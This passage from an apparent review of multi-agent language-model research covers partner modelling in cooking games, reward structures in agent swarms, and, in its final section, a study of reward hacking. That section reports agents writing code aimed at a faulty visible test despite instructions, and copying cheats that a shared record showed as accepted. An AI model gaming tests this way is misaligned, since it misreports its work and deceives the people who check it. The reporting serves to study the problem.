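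The comparison agent, ProAgent, identified its partner's job about as well as the new agent did (78 versus 79 per cent of the time in the open kitchen). But even when ProAgent identified the job correctly, its own job failed to complement its partner's 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the new agent. In the football game, GPT-4 had the same trouble adapting to what it knew.

The researchers separately tested having the language model read the estimate and having the program use it to interrupt. The table gives average rewards with two groups of partners in the open kitchen.

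| Use of the estimate | Partners that prefer plating and washing | Partners that prefer fetching ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt and to interrupt | 1,533 | 1,420 |
| Only to interrupt | 1,405 | 1,325 |
| Only in the prompt | 1,190 | 1,110 |
| Neither | 1,080 | 1,015 |

Rewards varied a lot between games, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. The larger gain from interrupting suggests that a partner model is most useful when it changes the agent's actions at the right moment. Agents that followed simpler rules, such as replanning every ten steps, earned similar rewards but usually replanned far more often. With the first group of partners, the new agent replanned twice per game, compared with 43 times under the ten-step rule.

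The method has limits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, with partners that prefer fetching ingredients, the agent earned 506, while a version that did not use the estimate earned 607. Agents trained by reinforcement learning also did better than the agent in most of the nine settings. The program can only recognise jobs on a list that the researchers wrote, and it assumes that the partner would carry out each job as the agent itself would.

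### Learning what a partner is thinking

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of modelling a partner, with the same language model (Qwen3-8B) and the same cooking tasks for each. This removes two of the differences that make the earlier studies hard to compare.

The researchers' own method expresses the prediction as lists of numbers instead of words. While two copies of the model play together, they record one copy's written reasoning and take ten samples of the network's internal activity from it. They train the other copy, which cannot see that reasoning, to produce ten similar lists from its own view of the game. After training, the agent generates these lists before each decision and uses them as part of its input. The idea is that the numbers can represent several possibilities about the partner at once, while a sentence tends to commit the agent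 to one guess.

| How the agent models its partner | Average Overcooked score |
|---|---|
| No special method | 94.7 |
| A prompt to think about the partner's goals and next actions | 96.4 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Estimating the partner's order of reasoning, as Mu and colleagues do | 98.9 |
| Training to produce the ten lists of numbers | 106.7 |
| Being told the partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

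Accurate information about the partner therefore raised the score by 23 points, but a prompt to think about the partner raised it by less than 2. In one of the three kitchens, the prompt lowered the score from 90.0 to 86.7. The difference between the two gains supports the idea that inaccurate predictions are part of the problem in the household study, although nobody has repeated the comparison there.

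The trained agent was also better at answering questions about its partner. It correctly chose the partner's next action from six options 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the untrained model. When cooking with GPT-5.4, a partner it had not trained with, it still scored 17.3 points more than the untrained model did.

In a negotiation between six parties with private preferences, training raised the share of successful deals from 62 to 71 per cent. In Hanabi, it raised the average score from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25, still far below the 22.07 that Hu and colleagues' specialised agents averaged with unfamiliar partners in 2020. The method also requires access to the reasoning of a training partner, which must be a copy of the same model.

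### Common and individual rewards

All the cooking and household agents had a common goal. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested agents that can exchange messages but have individual rewards. They trained *swarms*, groups of copies of one language model that work at the same time, with no leader or assigned roles.

In the first task, each of four agents received a private number, and the swarm succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. With a common reward, a correct list from any agent benefited all of them, whereas with individual rewards it benefited only the agent that submitted it. After training, the swarms succeeded 93 per cent of the time with a common reward and 13 per cent with individual rewards.

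The agents with individual rewards increasingly read the others' messages before sending their own numbers, and many eventually sent nothing. An agent's own number was useful only to its teammates, so the agent had no reason to send it. When everyone waited, nobody could complete the list. The agents with a common reward moved towards a convention in which each sent its number to everyone once. They could rely on this convention without working out what each teammate was thinking.

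Even with a common reward, passing on information became harder as the swarm grew. Suppose each message has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a particular agent and being recorded correctly. In a swarm of four, that agent will have all three of the other agents' numbers 73 per cent of the time, but in a swarm of sixteen it will have all fifteen only 21 per cent of the time. The trained swarms still outperformed the alternatives with up to twelve agents, but all the methods struggled with sixteen.

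The second task was to find the exit from a branching set of rooms. Any agent could succeed alone, but reports from the others could save it from searching the same branches. On this task, swarms with individual rewards did about as well as those with a common reward. Removing messages from swarms with a common reward lowered their success rate by 19 percentage points, partly because their agents tended to try the same doors first.

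Jha and colleagues conclude that individual rewards are enough when each agent can use the information to succeed by itself, but not when an agent has to help others at no benefit to itself. The result for private numbers is clear, but the contrast with exploration is less clear because only the exploring agents had first learned from examples that included useful messages. The researchers used only two tasks and small models, with one training run for each condition.

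A designer who controls every agent can give them all a common reward, but companies whose agents work together may be unable to do this. Under an agreement like GenCoord's, an agent has no reason to reveal information that benefits only its partner.

### Cheating alone and in a group

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that predictions of how an agent will behave in a team can be badly wrong when they are based on testing it alone. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, he gave language models programming problems in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. He told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

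When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too.

These agents used the same model and had the same rule against cheating, but their situations differed in more than one way. The team instructions also said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. That sentence alone raised cheating to 44 per cent among agents working by themselves. Without it, 6 per cent of team agents who saw an empty record cheated. In a later experiment that included the sentence, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent. For another model, gpt-4.1, the same addition raised it from 9 to 86 per cent. Vaid put these cheats in the record himself, so the increase was not just due to dishonest agents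 ending up together.

An accepted cheat might spread because it seems to give permission or because it shows agents how to pass the test. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the apparent approval mattered. Another experiment supports the second explanation. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

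Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if it showed that the system had.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and the record did not show whether its work had been accepted. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But the spread depended on the task. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

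Most of these experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. Responses also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
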